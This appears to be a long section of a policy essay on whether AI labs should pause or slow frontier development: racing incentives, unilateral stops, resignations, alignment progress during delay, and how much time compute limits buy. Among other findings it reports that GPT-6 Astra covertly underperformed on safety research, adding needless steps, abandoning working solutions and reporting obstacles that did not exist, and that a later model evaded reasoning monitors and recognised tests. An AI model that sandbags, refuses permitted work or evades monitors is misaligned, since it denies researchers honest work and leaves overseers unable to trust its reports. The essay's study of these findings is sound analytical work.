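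OpenAI has allowed for this pressure in its own rules. Rodriguez notes that a 2025 update to its safety framework let the company relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. She also reports that OpenAI released its model Astra even though testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

The pressure extends to the people inside a company. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 statement, the software designer Andy Matuschak complains that the statement omits the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of whom gain from going faster. Many employees own shares that could lose much of their value in a pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* recommends paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value if the company paused, but companies that need cash for chips have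 a strong reason to pay in shares instead.

Good intentions can also help a company compete. Mikhail Samin writes in his LessWrong *Shortform* that OpenAI once attracted talented people because it was a nonprofit, and that Anthropic now attracts them by talking about safety. If so, a researcher who would never work for an openly reckless company may still help make frontier models more capable.

The argument has limits. Businesses pay for reliable models, because an agent that deletes a customer's files will soon lose that customer. Anthropic has grown very fast with a reputation for care, and OpenAI paused its largest training run for several weeks in 2026 and stayed at the frontier. But the market mainly rewards safety that buyers can see. A buyer who pays more for a model with a slightly lower chance of causing human extinction gets no more protection than everyone else, so few will pay.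 Only a law or a shared agreement can easily make all competitors bear the cost of reducing that risk.

### Everyone thinks they are the good side

In his reply to Alexander, in which he says he has only medium confidence, Buterin uses a distinction Alexander made in the 2010s between *asymmetric* weapons, which work better for people who are right, and *symmetric* weapons, which work just as well for people who are wrong. Alexander's example of an asymmetric weapon was logical debate, which can prove only true things when done properly. Violence is symmetric. If both sides use symmetric weapons, the better side can win only by luck.

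Buterin thinks Plan C abandons this principle. Whoever has the most powerful AI has a great advantage, whatever their values, and anyone can argue that they should get it first because they are more responsible. Suppose five companies each believe that their own system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and that any rival's has a 40% chance. All five decide to race. They can't all be right, since each thinks the other four systems are twice as dangerous as their makers do, but none of them can tell which companies are mistaken.

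Buterin also worries about conflicts in which no side is simply the bad one. If opponents usually have reasons as good as ours, showing them no mercy because we are sure we are right will ruin things for everyone. A Chinese laboratory that publishes its models may sincerely believe it is keeping a few American companies from dominating the world. He has some sympathy for such laboratories and dislikes calling them "distillation attackers".

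Some companies may still be more careful than the rest, even if careless companies claim to be careful too. But a developer's confidence in itself is poor evidence, and the history of these companies gives good reason to discount it. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, and OpenAI is now the rival that many supporters of Plan C want Anthropic to beat. To persuade outsiders, a company needs evidence that a careless company couldn't easily produce, such as the findings of independent inspectors or a large sacrifice that its competitors refused to make.

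Alexander replies that he would try to bargain first. But the careful companies would have to bargain while trying to widen their lead, so the other side may reasonably doubt that they intend to stop.

### Whether it is wrong whatever others do

Some opponents of Plan C don't think the decision should depend on a forecast. A *deontologist* believes that some acts are wrong in themselves, even when they would lead to a better result. Mowshowitz says he isn't one, but he finds building superintelligence under present conditions "rather deontologically evil". He accepts that somebody might weigh the harms and benefits and build it anyway, but thinks they shouldn't pretend it isn't evil in this sense. He rejects outright the excuse that someone else will build it if they don't. He also rejects Alexander's comparison between building frontier AI and using it, because one person's use adds only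 a tiny amount to a company's income.

One reason to agree with him is that the people at risk from AI have mostly had no say. No hospital would let a doctor give people a drug without their consent if it had a one-in-four chance of killing them, even if a worse doctor was on the way with a more dangerous drug. Alexander's overall estimate of the risk from AI is also one in four.

The excuse isn't always worthless, though. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain is about to shoot twenty prisoners, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots the other one. Many people think Jim should accept, even though he would be killing an innocent person. But Jim knows what the captain will do and that accepting will save nineteen lives, whereas a developer doesn't know what its rivals will build or whether its own system will be safer. The more uncertain those facts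 are, the weaker its excuse is.

Pace offers several comparisons to replace Alexander's examples of elections, wars and nuclear weapons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In another, a new social media site is so addictive that its users are dying, and a competitor builds an equally deadly one, planning to make it safe once everybody has joined. Pace asks whether we would reward the second group in each case or stop it too.

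Most of us would stop both, but in the Mexican example we imagine being the government, which can do so. The comparison is a good guide for governments and voters, who shouldn't exempt a company from a ban just because it means well, but it is less useful to a company that can stop only itself. Pace's last example fits that case better. An employee's company, which used to work on AI safety, starts building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety than its rival's. Pace asks whether the employee should stay. The example works if "doomsday device" is an accurate description, but Alexander would reply that a careful company has a good chance of building something else.

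### Stopping with a plan to resume

Geoffrey Irving, who did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, defends a temporary unilateral stop. The company would move its frontier staff to alignment and product work, then resume frontier development if its rivals didn't stop too. It would give up much less this way than by leaving the race for good.

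SURA, as Alexander defines it, has no plan for what happens if the race continues. Irving considers this version a straw man because his company has such a plan. If the attempt fails, the company loses only some time and still has its staff, chips and income. Plan C remains possible, though with a smaller lead.

A temporary stop can be worthwhile at a lower chance of success than a permanent one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25% if the race continues and 15% if the leading developers pause together. If a failed temporary stop adds one percentage point to the risk, the attempt is worthwhile whenever it has more than a one-in-eleven chance of starting a joint pause. If a failed permanent stop adds five points, because it takes a careful company out of the race, it needs more than a one-in-three chance. These figures are illustrative, and a failed stop might also reduce the risk by giving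 alignment researchers more time, or increase it by convincing governments that pauses don't work.

Irving also thinks that few people would have to agree. In an article by Tom Reed, he lists the heads of the AI companies, possibly some people in China, and the leaders of a couple of countries. He says the company heads don't want to hear the argument and "only want to do the non-unilateral things". The conditional promise that Alexander prefers lets every company continue indefinitely while it waits for another to stop first. A company that stops shows that it is willing to make sacrifices for a pause.

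Stopping first may also avoid a legal problem. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together. A company that stops on its own doesn't need an agreement, although regulators might still object if it publicly made its plans depend on its competitors' decisions.

Rivals could wait for the company to end its pause. If they expect it to resume after three months, they can keep training and gain three months on it. They have more reason to pause if they too fear what they are building, and if they think the company would stop again whenever they did. The company must then judge whether they have really paused, since a rival might delay one visible training run while it improves its methods in private.

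Irving's objection to the conditional promise, that companies handle ambiguous evidence badly, also applies to his own plan. Under the conditional promise, a company that can't tell what its rivals are doing keeps racing, whereas under Irving's plan it has already stopped and stays stopped until somebody makes the case for resuming. With investors and staff pressing to resume, somebody would probably make that case soon.

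### Resigning

Individual employees can stop even when their company won't. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times, one former colleague wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said what they had all been saying. Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts, and some workers began urging their executives to pause. The same week, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace.

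Mowshowitz thinks it's obvious that people who quit and raise the alarm make a difference. The timing supports him, but Coxon wasn't the only influence. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and many researchers were already alarmed. Earlier resignations seem to have achieved less. Entrepreneur's *Researchers Leave OpenAI, Anthropic With Dire Warnings* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February with a warning that "the world is in peril". He didn't say exactly why he was leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, mainly over advertising and the possible manipulation of users. Neither departure led to a comparable call for a slowdown from the companies' leaders. A resignation probably has the most effect when it makes public a worry that many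 colleagues already share.

Employees can also speak out without leaving. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) discusses a July letter signed by 1,224 people at frontier companies, who described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. This was easier than endorsing Coxon's position, because the signatories asked only for the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now.

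A credible threat to leave together may be stronger than either. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back within days. But staff used this power to restore a chief executive when many of them were hoping to sell shares at a high price. Getting people to use it against their own financial interests is much harder.

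The obvious objection to quitting is that the worried people leave and the optimists stay. Suppose half of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried about catastrophe. If 30 of them resign and only one in five of their replacements is worried, the worried share falls from 50% to 26%. The company may then be less likely to notice a dangerous result, or to stop when it does. How much this matters depends on the jobs of the researchers who left and whether they had any influence. The loss is greatest if they tested models for hidden faults and smallest if they made models more capable. SURA asks both groups to quit, but the case for quitting is much stronger for those who make models more capable.

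### Who would lead instead

The same reply applies to whole companies. One commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that a unilateral halt "differentially advantages the least responsible actors". Anthropic made a similar point in its June 2026 report on AI systems that build their successors, warning that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead" (quoted by Jungpil Hahn in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention*).

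If Anthropic stopped, the companies most likely to inherit its lead would be OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also began with founders who feared AI. The world would therefore lose the difference between Anthropic and those companies, not between Anthropic and a company with no safety staff. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, and its system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If its replacement's system had a 25% chance, Anthropic's departure would add less than two percentage points to the overall risk, and having one fewer competitor might reduce the risk by at least that much. If the replacement's system had a 60% chance, the departure would add about 13 points, and stopping while others continued would be much harder to justify.

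If a company closed, some of its researchers and computing power would also go to its rivals. Irving's version avoids this as long as existing products can support the company, but it does less to address competition from China. If every leading American company stopped, the remaining leading developers would be ones that American safety researchers have little access to and even less influence over, so the case for resuming would grow stronger each month that Chinese companies continued.

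## Whether added time becomes alignment progress

A pause stops developers from building more capable models, but alignment researchers may need those models for their work. If they do, researchers could end a long pause knowing little more about aligning a superintelligence than they did at the start. Safety progress, the share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes, would then be close to zero during the pause.

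### Why researchers may need stronger models

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but gives two reasons why alignment research might depend on progress at the frontier. Results from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones, as Amodei also argues, and capable systems can do some of the research themselves. In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher as good as a person and use it to align more powerful systems, but it disbanded the team responsible the following year.

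If alignment depends on the frontier in these ways, slowing AI down also slows alignment research, and delay helps less than its supporters hope. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that alignment research may need stronger models but doesn't need them to arrive quickly, because researchers also need time with each model. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each model or work with it before a better one replaces it, so they know less when each new level of capability arrives.

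This is a good argument for a slowdown but a weaker one for a full stop, in which researchers get more time with one generation of models but never study the next. How much the extra time helps depends on how soon they run out of things to learn. Suppose that each year they learn half of what remains to be learned from a model. If a better model arrives after six months, they have learned 29% of the total. They would learn 50% in a year, 75% in two years and 94% in four. On these made-up numbers, researchers would learn more from one extra year at each of four levels than from four extra years at one. A required wait between models would spread the time out this way, as would Plan A's gradually rising limit. A full stop makes more sense if the next level is already too dangerous to build.

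Racing also makes some safety research less useful, since tests for danger and methods of control protect people only if developers can stop when a model becomes too dangerous.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that alignment would remove only one of several dangers. Somebody could use an aligned AGI to seize power, or a country could start a war to prevent its rival from getting one. People could also gradually hand over power to AI systems because their competitors were doing so. Better models may help people deliberate, but legislation, treaties and public debate will still take time, and a race encourages companies and governments to keep secrets from the public. A delay could help with these dangers even while alignment research was making no progress.

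### Whether slower means more careful

People can also waste the time they gain. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, complains that advocates of slowing down never explain how going slower would lead to more care or better decisions. He allows one exception, Yudkowsky's plan to wait for smarter people. Landau-Taylor expects that a government that became convinced of AI's importance would develop it for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt.

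Readers of the essay replied that most advocates of delay want time for technical research, which accumulates even if institutions grow no wiser. One said he would feel good about the field's progress if it had a hundred years, especially since two decades of spending on it probably totaled less than one year's budget at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Another, much gloomier, said the number of people working on alignment had grown about a hundredfold but most of them had avoided the hard problems. This reader thought even someone with a century to build the field properly would have perhaps a 25% chance of success. Spread evenly over the century, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, much too slow to make up for the deaths during the wait if we count only people alive today.

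Research can accumulate during a delay, which is a real answer to Landau-Taylor, but only if somebody pays for it and chooses worthwhile problems. A company barred from training a larger model can move its staff and chips to alignment, as Irving proposes, or use them to make its existing products cheaper. It can do either unless the terms of the pause specify which.

### What past research needed

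Published work gives a partial test of how much alignment research depends on the frontier. The author of a 2026 analysis collected 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taking them from three annual reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored 477 of them for how far their main result depended on advanced AI. The other 44 gave too little evidence to score. The scale had four levels:

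1. The work needed no AI model at all, like a mathematical definition of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward without doing what its designers wanted.
2. Models behind the frontier were enough.
3. Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones could establish the main result. In one experiment on AI agents that resorted to blackmail, testing frontier models made the finding more relevant, but weaker models also blackmailed people.
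4. Only a frontier model could establish the result, as when OpenAI taught its o1 model to reason about safety rules before answering.

Very few results depended on the frontier:

| Score | All scored work | Most cited quarter | Work involving frontier companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 64.4% | 44.8% | 47.3% |
| 3 | 32.9% | 47.9% | 46.6% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 7.3% | 6.1% |

Evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, had a median score of 3, compared with 2 for interpretability and 1 for theory. All 43 theory papers scored 1 or 2. Research on control and monitoring had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9%, probably because researchers can't tell whether a safeguard works by testing it on a model too weak to defeat it. A pause would therefore do little harm to theory, but researchers who test safeguards would soon want a stronger model.

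The author warns that the results are descriptive and can't show what researchers would have achieved without progress in AI. The scores are also rough. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the author's hand scores on five of ten papers and was one level off on the other five, so the size of the middle category is uncertain. But frontier dependence stayed rare, at 5% of a sample of 100, even when the author rewrote the instructions to favour it. A larger limitation is that the analysis covers only published work, and the companies that own frontier models may never publish the research that most needs them.

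What counts as "behind the frontier" also changes over time. A model that trailed the field in 2025 would have led it a few years earlier, so researchers who didn't need the newest model still benefited from past progress. Before 2023, 88% of the work scored 1 or 2. The share fell to 61% in 2023, after capable chat models became available, and barely changed over the next two years, even though models improved enormously. One large advance seems to have created several years of work for researchers. This suggests that they would have plenty to do during a pause of a few years, but it is poor evidence about a pause of several decades. It also doesn't show that their work would help align a superintelligence, since a paper may be possible without a frontier model because it avoids the hardest part of the problem.

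### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems now do some alignment research, so we can begin to test how much they help. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that retrains models to reduce safety failures with very little human involvement. It reduced *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear), political bias, and the success of one kind of *jailbreak* (a trick that gets a model to break its rules).

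In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their AI agents the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people trying to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved on their results until they outperformed human researchers. The team says alignment has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If so, extra time would be useful even without AI help, because researchers could work through the ideas they already have. In its April 2026 post on this work, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic asks whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they help the people building the models' successors.

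A broader test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents invented training methods and data, tried them on a model, and kept what improved its scores on safety benchmarks without making it less capable. They succeeded on all ten. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one they had experimented on.

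According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents did so by testing one idea after another, so the result shows how well they search when they can check immediately whether an idea worked.

These results weaken the argument that alignment must wait for better AI. The agents used an existing model, so a pause at the present frontier would leave researchers with at least this much help. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure. A version of the paper with a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), contrasts these failures with problems such as supervising systems more capable than people or getting a model to reveal what it knows. Chen and colleagues write that whether automation speeds progress towards aligned AI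 "is hard to measure".

### Why success may not carry over to superhuman systems

People can recognise each of the ten failures. For example, a tester who knows what a model believes can tell when it lies, and a benchmark combines many such judgements into a score. But a superhuman system might propose a new drug, or a design for its own successor, that no human expert could judge, and researchers would then have no reliable score for their agents to improve.

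Weak-to-strong experiments imitate this problem, but researchers can check the strong model's answers against known correct ones. Nobody will have correct answers to check against for questions that only a superhuman system can solve. The strong model has also learned from human writing, so it probably already has the concepts needed for the task its weaker supervisor is training it on. A superintelligence might reason with concepts that its human supervisors don't have.

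Training a model against a deception test can also raise its score by making it better at noticing tests rather than more honest. New benchmarks reveal when a method works on only one test, but a model that recognises tests in general could pass them all. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some experiments it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

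Success on a model 4.7 times as large is encouraging, but GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2. A bigger difficulty than size is that no experiment on a weaker model can substitute for Yudkowsky's first critical try.

Automated research on measurable problems may still help with those that can't be measured. Agents could first build and test better ways of checking AI work, such as tools that reveal what happens inside a model or methods for catching deliberate sabotage. People could then use those tools to check research that has no benchmark. They would need to confirm that each tool works before relying on it for the next step, which is a reason to want more time.

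### When the AI researcher holds back

This plan also requires the agents to work as well as they can. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research than on similar capabilities research, often without telling anyone. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that OpenAI staff had first noticed the problem in August. Astra repeatedly added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist. A project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

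To test this, OpenAI wrote pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the capabilities versions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

The gap of six percentage points shrank only to five when OpenAI excluded the cases where Astra openly refused, and to 4.7 when it also excluded those where Astra decided in its written reasoning to hold back. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every case with even a brief ethical doubt. Monitors that look for an explicit plan to underperform would therefore miss most of the problem.

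Astra's underperformance on safety research tasks is most likely due to excessive caution. Safety researchers often ask a model to do things that look harmful, such as writing an attack or training another model to avoid its monitors. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in its written reasoning. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks the model is just uncomfortable with such tasks. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Soares took the finding as a sign that developers don't know what is going on inside their models and should back off.

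Even if caution is the whole explanation, researchers who rely on Astra could conclude that a good method doesn't work. OpenAI found that the gap grew from almost nothing to six points during a late stage of training, but hadn't established the cause. Researchers caught the problem partly because they had another model to compare Astra with. If every available model had shared the fault, they might have thought the project had stalled only because it was difficult.

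The damage would be greater in a race than in a pause. Suppose AI help is worth three times the work of the human staff, so that capabilities research goes four times as fast. If safety research loses 40% of that help, it goes only 2.8 times as fast. During a pause in capabilities work, this loss would slow safety research, but in a race safety research would also fall further behind capabilities research.

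### When a month of delay is worth most

If AI assistance doubles what alignment researchers can do, half a year of delay after the assistance arrives is worth a year before it. Some people think the difference is much larger, with most safety work so far worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to the danger. At a ratio of ten to one, a little over five weeks of late work would equal a year of work now. Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then pause relies on a burst of progress like this.

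An early pause might even shorten a later period when time is more valuable. Suppose chips and training methods accumulate during a one-year pause, so that the last stage before superintelligence is half a year shorter. If research in that stage is 1.5 times as productive as research today, the pause gains the equivalent of three months of today's research. If it is twice as productive, the pause gains nothing, and if it is ten times as productive, the pause loses the equivalent of four years. This is a serious objection to an early pause that leaves chipmaking and research on training methods alone, but it has much less force against a treaty that restricts them too.

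Productivity isn't everything, however, because some research has to happen in order. A theorist may need a good definition of a goal before proving anything about goals, and a proof before designing a test. Suppose a research programme requires W years of work in total, and its longest chain of dependent steps would take one person S years. With N workers, each v times as fast as a researcher today, it takes at least

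time = the larger of W/(Nv) and S/v

A research programme might involve 1,000 researcher-years of work, including a 15-year chain of steps that must be done in order. Twenty researchers would need at least 50 years to finish it. A hundred would need 15, and so would a million, because adding people doesn't shorten the chain. If AI doubled everyone's speed, the hundred could finish in seven and a half years. Large numbers of AI researchers working at human speed would therefore greatly speed up a field with thousands of separate experiments to run, but do little for a theory that has to develop one idea at a time. Faster AI researchers would help with both, except where a step has to wait for a training run or for a person to check a proof.

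Suppose AI researchers are five years away and theorists begin the 15-year chain today. When the AI arrives, ten years of the chain will remain. If AI only adds more workers, the theorists need a ten-year delay, which can come early or late. If AI makes every step five times as fast, a two-year delay is enough, provided it comes after the AI arrives. If the theorists don't start until the AI arrives, they need fifteen years in the first case and three in the second. Long chains are therefore a strong reason to begin theoretical research early, but only a weak reason to prefer an early pause.

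The valuable late period may already have begun. In November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Afterwards, according to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo's baseline forecast became an explosion of AI self-improvement in 2027, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously but thinks people have revised their forecasts too far, and advises them to prepare for a fairly normal 2029 as well.

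Nobody can be sure of choosing the best moment for a pause, and a pause may be harder to get later, as Dickens argues. If a month of delay will be worth twice as much in two years, waiting makes sense only if the chance of getting a pause then is at least half what it is now. If AI researchers hold back on safety work, as Astra did, the later months will be worth less, so the chance of getting a pause then would have to be higher to justify waiting.

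## How much time can be bought

Holding up one part of AI development for six weeks may postpone dangerous AI by only a few days, because other research continues and rivals may not slow down at all. The useful figure is therefore how much later a dangerous level of capability arrives, which can be much less than the delay a company announces.

### Waiting periods and training pauses

The AI Futures Project has modelled the measures that Amodei proposed or adopted in November. Lifland reports that the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians, and the range around each is wide.

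The wait gains so little because researchers keep working during it with the previous model. Suppose that each generation of models doubles the speed of research, and that building a new generation would take people a year without AI. With no waits, four generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 22.5 months in all. If researchers must wait three months before using each new model, the generations take 12, 7.5, 4.5 and 3 months, or 27 in all. The three waits last nine months but delay the fourth generation by only four and a half, because researchers using the older model still work at half the speed they would with the new one. If each model made research only 10% faster than the last, a three-month wait would set developers back about eight days.

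Lifland assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, and he calls these assumptions generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might improve its models in steps too small to trigger it. Congress would also have to act almost immediately to meet that start date. After METR's November report, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #194* that there was a real chance of superintelligence within a year. If AI took over its own development during 2027, a law that took effect that autumn would come too late for much of that process.

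Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay gains only two or three days, which implies that more than nine tenths of the delay is lost. During the delay, researchers can keep testing ideas at a smaller scale, and what they learn improves the later training run. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei accepts that this smaller-scale research will offset some of the delay, but by no means all of it.

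He nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial" for a company in such a close race, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He and Lifland may both be right. A company can lose many customers by releasing a model six weeks late, even if the delay hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous. The delay may also be useful for reasons other than its length. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, monitoring and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It has also begun training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. If the engineers stay in those roles after January, moving them could matter more than the six weeks.

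### Slowing all the research at once

A company barred from starting a large training run can use the idle chips for experiments, but a limit on its total computing power for research would prevent that. *How much slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimates the effect of cutting that total to a tenth, counting experiments, AI agents that do research, and final training runs. *Takeoff*, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, would take about six times as long, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to eight times. If takeoff would otherwise last a year, the cut would add about five years.

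Governments could instead let computing power keep growing, but more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a person would need. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of task length, so three years of progress would take six. However, the model assumes that better methods come from experiments that need ever more computing power. This rules out a *software-only singularity*, where AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on existing chips. If such a singularity is possible, a slowdown in chips alone would gain less time.

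These results help explain why Lifland prefers limits on computing power for research over Amodei's proposal, which would block models that reach a dangerous level without matching safety work. A limit on computing power also doesn't require anyone to judge correctly how dangerous a model is, which evaluators still do badly.

Such a limit need not be fixed. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that nobody can time a full pause well, because nobody knows when extra time will be most useful. The essay proposes a hard cap on a company's research computing, a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs to make evasion harder. The tax is meant to address harms that grow gradually with capability and require time for society to adapt, while the caps are meant to address dangers that could arise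 suddenly, such as misalignment. A government could tighten or relax these rules as it learned more, but it would face constant lobbying to relax them. A treaty with a fixed limit might resist that pressure better.

### How long the leads are

Developers who slow down while their rivals don't can delay a given level of AI by at most their lead. If a company stops for six months and its nearest rival is two months behind, the rival reaches that level two months after the company would have. A longer delay requires a wider agreement, unless slowing the leader also slows the followers.

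Plan C depends entirely on such a lead. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) gives leads of six months and two months as examples, while Habryka's criticism concerned a lead of 6 to 12 months. If AI help made six months worth about a year and a half of research, two months would be worth only about six months of research.

The leads between American companies are shorter than Plan C needs. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In mid-November, Mowshowitz rated the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic almost equal. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed that the latest ranked first on a coding index. If Anthropic and OpenAI paused while Google continued, they could expect to gain a few months at most. To get six months, the pause has to include every leading American company, so that the nearest competitor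 is Chinese.

Estimates of the American lead over China are fairly consistent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. The article adds two months because Epoch compares release dates, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and quotes Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks as saying six to nine. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A joint American pause would therefore have roughly seven to nine months before Chinese models caught up, which is towards the lower end of the range that Habryka thought far too short.

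The gap between closed models, which companies run on their own computers, and *open models*, which anyone can download, is probably similar, because most Chinese companies publish their best models. 80,000 Hours warns that people should expect the dangers they fear from the best American model to come from a Chinese one about six months later. Once a developer has published such a model, a later pause cannot remove the copies people already have. For dangers such as hacking, defenders may therefore have only six months to prepare.

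Plan A needs far more time than any American lead over China could provide, so it can't work without China. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a pause of a couple of years, which is more than twice the current lead, and the plan then holds AI below superintelligence for much longer.

#### Whether China would overtake

The lead might last longer than these figures suggest, because Chinese companies gain a lot from following close behind. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They can train on the answers of American models, buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and use methods others have already tested.

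The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation lets the Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk suggests that other kinds of copying add somewhat to that.

If American companies withheld each new model from the public for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer for something to copy, so the gap between them might hardly change. But the American companies' internal models would keep improving just as fast. The companies would have more time to test each model before releasing it, though it could still escape or deceive its makers.

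Cutting computing power does slow that growth, and it shortens the lead less than one might expect. If 16 times the computing power, or four doublings, gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds a little over three. American companies that gave up half of their research computing would lose about three months of the lead. A tenfold cut, which might make takeoff six times slower, would lose them about 11 of the 13 months, even before any copying. On these rough figures, the United States could slow down moderately by itself, but a slowdown of several years would require China to join.

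Better protection against copying could help in the meantime. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its defences have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90 to 99%. But it expects attackers to find ways around them, and resellers in China already offer access to Claude through other countries. Coding ability is particularly hard to protect because, even if a company hides a model's reasoning, customers can still see the files the model edits and the tests it runs, and can train another model on them. According to ChinaTalk, coding is also where China is closest to the United States. An AI needs the same ability to build its successor, so the US lead may be shortest where Plan C most depends on it.

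### Whether the time would be lost again later

A pause that gains a year may lose part of it to overhang, the chips and methods that accumulate unused during the pause. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, overhang leads to rapid progress only if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if developers can then make up most of the progress they missed.

Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold during a one-year pause. When the pause ends, a developer can begin a run four times larger, but it still has to complete that run and fix the faults that appear only at the new scale. It has also missed a year of the experiments the pause prohibited. If it makes up eight of the twelve months almost at once, the pause has still delayed the next level of AI by four months. But those eight months of progress would happen in a rush, with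 little time to study the models along the way.

A limit that rises gradually avoids the jump, as long as governments keep enforcing it. A pause might also lead companies to order fewer chips, though probably not many fewer, because they would still need chips to run existing models for a growing number of customers. Better training methods are harder to control. A company short of computing power has more reason to look for more efficient ones, and some of these might work even better on the larger stock of chips it may use later. A treaty can reduce this danger by restricting research as well, but this would require the intrusive monitoring that worries Carlsmith.

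The objection is weakest against a permanent waiting period between models. Developers never reach a final day when they can suddenly use everything they have saved up, and they keep using their chips and older models while they wait.

### When only careful developers slow down

A voluntary delay can also change who leads. If Anthropic is four weeks ahead of a competitor and stops all work for six weeks, the world gains at most four weeks, and the competitor ends up two weeks ahead. Someone who thinks Anthropic is much safer than that competitor may think that losing the lead outweighs the benefit of the delay.

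Anthropic's actual delay is probably too narrow to have this effect by itself. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This could cost the company a lot of money, but it could still use its models for research, and competitors would have less to copy.

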